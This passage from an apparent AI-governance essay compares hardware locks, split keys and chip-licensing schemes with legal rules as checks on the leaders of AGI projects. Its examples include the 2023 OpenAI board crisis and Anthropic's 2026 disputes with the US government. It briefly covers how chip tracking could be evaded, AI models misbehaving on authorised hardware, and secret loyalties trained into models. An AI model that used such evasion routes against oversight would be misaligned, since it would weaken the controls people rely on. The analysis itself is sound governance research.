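*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that governments could track new AI chips from the factory to the data centre because so few companies make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns, and three companies make the high-speed memory. This concentration helps inspectors only if they can enter the factories without the leaders' permission. The partners should keep at least one essential supplier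 outside the leaders' control, so that it can stop deliveries if the project starts making unrestricted chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could spread the supply chain among themselves so that none could make chips alone.

The partners could also make some of the security parts themselves. Aarne and Petrie describe a design in which rival blocs each supply a guarantee processor, and the chip locks if the two processors disagree. Petrie and Aarne would like a guarantee processor with about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, so partners who cannot make advanced AI chips might still be able to make one. However, a faulty or sabotaged processor from either side could stop the chip.

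Even perfect control of new chips would not cover existing ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but located data centres holding only 15%. Satellites can reliably find a data centre that uses more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. If each of those chips did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they would need about 290 days to do 10²⁶ operations. Training a large new model secretly would therefore be slow, but leaders could run an existing one on far fewer chips. To prevent this, the project would have to train the model on flexHEG chips from the start and encrypt its weights so that only approved flexHEG chips could decrypt them.

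The leaders would also be unusually capable attackers. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) criticises existing proposals for assuming that the attacker is someone who should not have the chips. The paper focuses on AI models that misbehave on chips they are allowed to use, but the criticism applies equally to a project's leaders. They would own the chips, employ engineers who understood them, and be able to study as many as they liked.

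If the partners can secure the factories and the existing chips, they could issue one-month licences and stop issuing them if the leaders broke the rules. As with the nine countries' kill switches, this would work better than a stop signal, which the leaders could block. The leaders would need no veto over tighter rules, since the system is supposed to work without their consent. They would still need protection from partners who might withhold a licence to extort money, such as a rule that any four of seven partners could renew it.

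Petrie and colleagues also describe a less demanding option, a binding commitment, in which an owner locks its own chips to a ruleset for a fixed time and the chips prove this to others. A project could lock its chips for two years and promise to renew the lock six months before it ended. If the leaders failed to renew, the partners would have six months to respond while the old rules still applied. A mistaken rule would last at most two years, and no outside body would have lasting power over the project. But the leaders would still have to agree to the first lock, and the partners would have to ask for it while the leaders still needed their help.

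## Technical locks and legal rules compared

An AGI project can also bind its leaders by law, for example by giving an independent board the power to dismiss them. Legal rules are cheaper than the devices described so far and easier to correct. OpenAI's board has this power. In November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him five days later.

### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

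OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and OpenAI's *Our structure* states that the nonprofit has always governed and controlled it. Much of what outsiders know about Altman's dismissal comes from a trial in spring 2026, held after co-founder Elon Musk sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its mission. Natasha McCauley, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, described a structure meant to "resist pressure from investors", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). But the directors relied on the company's leaders for information, and McCauley testified that the directors had come to doubt what Altman told them.

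On 17 November 2023 the directors voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman. According to Piedmont Exedra, they relied partly on a report in which Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four, accused him of "a consistent pattern of lying". In public they said, more mildly, that he had not been "consistently candid" with them (Fortune, 2023). Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned in protest.

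Two days later, Nadella (2023) announced in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* that the two men and some colleagues would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft, which invested $13 billion in OpenAI over three deals. Hundreds of OpenAI's employees said they would follow. On 21 November the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Sutskever, who had changed sides, later testified that he had feared the instability would destroy the company. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Nadella denied demanding Altman's return but said Microsoft had made plans to hire him and other staff if necessary.

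No court overruled the directors. A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", although Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. The firm thought they had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or any warning to the main stakeholders, and had not expected to destabilise the company. It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products.

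The directors kept their legal power throughout, but they gave way because the staff could leave and Microsoft's offer made that threat believable. The directors could not have used noncompete agreements to keep the staff, since California law voids nearly all such agreements.

### What keys would have changed

Suppose that nobody could have run or copied OpenAI's weights unless three of the four directors approved it with keys that only the directors held. Employees who left could not have taken the newest model with them. If they had needed four months to train another, the directors would have had that long, instead of five days, to explain themselves, find a new chief executive and win back some of the staff.

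But Microsoft would have had a head start. It had a licence to use and sell OpenAI's technology and the right to place 20 of its own employees inside the company. According to Windows Central, Nadella told an interviewer that Microsoft could continue the work alone if OpenAI disappeared, saying, "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data." The keys would therefore have made little difference unless they covered any copies that Microsoft could use. Microsoft would probably have refused this condition or invested less, since Nadella testified that access to the technology was central to its willingness to invest.

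Keys would also have put the directors under more pressure. Refusing to unlock the weights would have shut down ChatGPT and increased the risk of the collapse that Sutskever feared. The keys might then have changed hands in the settlement, because three of the four directors who dismissed Altman left the board. Keyholders therefore need to be people without seats that a settlement can take away.

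It is also unclear whether the directors should have had a stronger lock. An irreversible device might have made a poor decision permanent if WilmerHale was right about their haste, but if Sutskever's report was right, the ease of reversing the decision let a leader escape oversight. The published summary is too short for outsiders to settle this.

### The attorneys general's conditions

In 2024 OpenAI planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. OpenAI wanted the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, to agree not to object. They had leverage until they agreed, and OpenAI changed the plan. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit, and the nonprofit stayed in control.

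The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the main conditions. The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a model's release even if the model is within the company's own risk limits. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors, which partly addresses the problem McCauley described.

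The signed agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the nonprofit to give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission, a change of control or the loss of its right to appoint directors. The attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to examine the proposed change. A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

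These terms bind OpenAI's leaders more tightly than the arrangements of 2023, but leaders could still escape them in several ways. The nonprofit controls the company through a special class of shares, which its directors may decide to give up. Most of those directors can also sit on the company's board, since the conditions require only two who do not and allow a year to meet that requirement. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. That is a little harsh, since the board had tried to do so by dismissing the chief executive, although the attempt failed. Halting a release would also not stop a leader from using an unreleased model privately, and the committee would have to discover that use before it could act.

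Microsoft can still help build a substitute. It keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first, according to Fortune (2025).

### When the government gives the order

The attorneys general used state power to restrain a company's leaders, but a government can also use that power to capture a project. Two disputes in 2026 showed how much power the American government already has over an AI company.

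On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). The company could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way around one model's safeguards that could turn the model into a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

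The Commerce Department had probably sent an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence. The department has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented. DW reported that the government lifted the controls at the end of June, after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks.

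A divided key would not have kept the models running, because outside keyholders can refuse to let a company run a model but cannot make it defy an order to switch one off. Keys do help against a demand that a company run a model for a purpose its rules forbid. The government considered something like this during a separate dispute with Anthropic, when officials raised the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require companies to fill its orders. If people in several other countries had held the necessary keys, Anthropic could not have complied alone.

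But export law could interfere with such an arrangement. Rozenshtein thinks model weights fit the export rules better than anything else about a model. An order like the one in June might forbid a project from sending shares of the key abroad, or its staff from working with foreign keyholders. The project should therefore distribute the shares before it has a model the government would want to control.

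The separate dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and declared the company a supply-chain risk. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) said there were two designations, under different laws. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government argued the military could not rely on a supplier that might "pull the plug" over its views.

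In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, treating Anthropic's influence over its own models as a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

A device that prevented a developer from altering or disabling a model after delivery would answer the Pentagon's objection, but it would also remove a check on how the Pentagon used the model. If a device let outsiders withhold the model, the government would have more reason to call the supplier a risk. Governments that buy AI will probably welcome locks that bind the developer but resist any that limit their own actions.

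### The cases side by side

The table covers the main existing systems and the two proposals. "Leader" means whoever runs the system or project.

| Case | Who is bound | Who holds the keys or the power | Can the leader build a substitute? | Who can be pressured | How a mistaken rule is repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear locks | Crews, guards and thieves | The military | The president does not need one | Officers who pass on orders | The government changes the procedure |
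| Internet root key | The operator, except in emergencies | Staff and three of seven outsiders | Yes, if the world's resolver operators accept a new key | The operator's staff and managers | The operator amends its rules or replaces the key |
| Apple's Cloud Key Vault | Apple | Nobody can change the software | Yes, for customers who keep updating | Apple | Apple wipes the machines and customers enrol again |
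| Tornado Cash's pools | Everyone | Nobody | Yes, but users need not move to it | Developers and websites | Nobody can repair it; users can only withdraw |
| Anthropic's weights | Individual employees | A second employee | The chief executive does not need one | Staff, through their employer | The company changes its controls |
| Nine-country project (proposed) | Its leaders and host governments | Any six of nine governments | Yes, by training another model | Allies that depend on the United States | Members vote or replace the treaty |
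| Shared rules in chips (proposed) | Chip owners | Several governments | Yes, by making unrestricted chips | Those governments and the chip makers | The governments sign an update |
| OpenAI in 2023 | The chief executive | The nonprofit's directors, by law | Yes, at Microsoft | The directors, through staff and investors | The directors reverse their decision |

The leader can build a substitute in most of these cases, but it is much less useful if it depends on other people accepting it. ICANN could install a new root key on its own machines, but resolvers around the world would reject it. Altman's substitute was a serious threat because the staff had said they would follow him. A leader whose AI could do the staff's work would not need them to follow, so partners who wanted to constrain that leader would have to control the chips instead.

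### Four tests

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that software regulates people much as law does. A law usually threatens a penalty that someone must decide to impose after the act, while a locked door or a password check takes effect at the moment of the act without anyone's decision. Lessig also worried that people may not notice a rule in software or know who wrote it, which makes the rule hard to challenge. Primavera De Filippi and Aaron Wright's *Blockchain and the Law* (2018) extends the argument to blockchain programs that keep running without an operator whom a court could order to stop them.

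#### Stopping an act before it happens

A lock does better than a legal rule here, at least for acts its designers can define. If a leader copies the weights or trains a secret loyalty into a model, a later judgment may not undo the harm. A case can also end without a ruling on whether the rules were broken. After three weeks of testimony in Musk's case, the jury decided he had sued too late and never ruled on whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises, as Goldman reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

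Law can also act in advance. The June order took two models away from the public in one evening, much faster than any court case, but it depended on Anthropic obeying it. A leader who expects to soon control the courts has less reason to obey such an order.

#### Resisting pressure on the enforcers

OpenAI's directors reinstated Sam Altman five days after firing him, when most of the staff had threatened to resign. A federal judge would have been harder to pressure, because federal judges are appointed for life and a company's staff cannot threaten a court by resigning. Volunteers who hold the keys to a technical lock have no comparable protection by default.

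Destroying the keys protects a rule from weak enforcers and leaves no keyholder to pressure, but De Filippi and Wright point out that governments can still act through developers, internet providers and hardware makers. The Tornado Cash prosecutions and Britain's demand to Apple followed this pattern. An AGI project would be more exposed than either Tornado Cash or Apple because of its data centres.

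#### Applying a rule to unforeseen facts

Law has a clear advantage over technical locks when a duty is open-ended. A contract can require "good faith" and leave a judge to decide what that means in a situation nobody imagined. De Filippi and Wright observe that programs suit precise duties, such as paying a sum on a date, far better than open-ended ones. A lock could require two signatures before a training run, but it could not determine whether the run served humanity.

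The same flexibility can help a government that wants more power. Export rules written mainly for goods and technical information did not obviously cover people who only send questions to a model on an American server, and Harvard Law Review called the rules a strained fit. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that many members doubted they already applied. The government acted anyway, and Anthropic had to comply before anyone could test the argument in court. A narrow technical rule would have been harder to stretch, though it would also have been less adaptable.

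#### Correcting error

The people responsible for a legal decision can reverse it quickly if they want to. OpenAI's board did so in five days and the Commerce Department in less than three weeks, while the owners of the frozen Parity wallets have been waiting since 2017 to regain access. A court can also award compensation, but a program can do so only if someone has set money aside for it.

A procedure for correcting mistakes can also be used to give in to pressure. OpenAI's directors gave in by the same kind of vote they would have used to correct an honest error, and nothing in the procedure distinguished the two. A longer procedure could have prevented the decision from being made by people in the middle of a crisis, though it would not have shown who was right.

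### The best case for each

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) defends the legal approach. It proposes that ordinary companies develop AGI and sell shares to investors worldwide, including foreign governments. Courts, banks and politicians already protect property, and Bostrom thinks these existing protections may prove more reliable than a new scheme invented for AGI. Wealthy and powerful shareholders would also have a personal interest in preventing a seizure of the company. Placing data centres in several countries would make a seizure even harder, and the host government would promise not to nationalise the company.

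The June order gives this view some support. Rozenshtein notes that the government wanted a quick settlement partly because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry. But the order shows that a government can gain a great deal of control without taking any property. Shareholders' rights offer even less protection against a company's own managers, who may use the model against the public while the share price rises. Bostrom accepts that technical measures could help, and mentions a system in which several parties could jointly disable critical hardware.

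The best argument for locks is that AI may replace the people the law depends on, in governments as well as companies. During South Korea's constitutional crisis in 2024, several military commanders refused orders, and Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that this probably prevented something worse. Obedient AI systems in the commanders' place would have followed those orders. A judge could still declare such an order illegal, but there might be nobody to enforce the ruling.

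One reply is to train the AI systems themselves to refuse. Forethought recommends research on "law-following AI", which would obey the law rather than simply its instructions. This could restore some of the protection that human subordinates provide, and it would handle unforeseen cases better than a fixed program. However, someone has to decide which laws count and how sure the system must be that an act is illegal. A leader who controls retraining can also remove the protection, so a law-following system still needs a lock on changes to its weights.

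### Combining law and locks

A legal duty could make keyholders harder to pressure. Suppose a contract and a statute both forbade them to approve a request unless an independent examiner had reviewed it and the project had stated its purpose. A keyholder could then tell a threatening official that approval would be a crime, much as a truck driver can point to a sign saying he cannot open the lock. The statute should protect keyholders from dismissal and provide for their legal costs, since the project could otherwise ruin them with lawsuits. California's agreement with OpenAI is a useful model for the duty because it requires directors to consider only the mission on questions of safety. Keyholders in different countries would still need separate laws, so that one legislature could not cancel the duty for all of them.

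Contracts can also block workarounds that a lock on the weights cannot. OpenAI's directors might have had a stronger position if Microsoft's licence had been suspended automatically during a dispute over control, or if Microsoft had been barred from providing data centres to a breakaway team. A project's partners could write both terms into agreements with investors and cloud companies. A supplier might still break its contract, but it would have to weigh damages and the loss of other customers against the value of the new business.

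Keys can give courts time to act. Under the California agreement, a nonprofit that skipped the 21 days' notice could face a lawsuit afterwards. If the company's machines rejected any change of control over the weights until 21 days after the attorney general signed a receipt for the notice, the nonprofit could not make the change without giving notice. The receipt must prove only that the notice arrived, or the attorney general could block a change by refusing to sign.

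A 21-day wait may be too short for a court to act. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026, and the California court temporarily blocked one designation on 26 March, at least 26 days later. A full ruling took until August. The wait should therefore last longer than a month, and a court should be able to extend it while a case continues. But a very long wait adds little if the leaders can train a new model in the meantime. If training takes four months and the lock does not cover it, waits between one and four months are the most useful. As training gets faster, this range will shrink and may disappear, in which case the lock has to cover training too.

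The lock should also be narrow. It could cover only copying the weights out of a secure site, retraining the model and changing the approval system, and leave everything that requires judgment to boards and courts. Changing any of these three rules might require six of nine keyholders to vote for the change twice, 90 days apart, and to publish the proposal after the first vote. A panic like the one at OpenAI could produce one vote but would probably have subsided before the second. If a mistaken rule cost the project $5 million a day, the wait would cost $450 million, which a large AI company could survive. Courts could lengthen the wait but not shorten it, so a government that captured a court could use it to delay a repair but not to open the lock.
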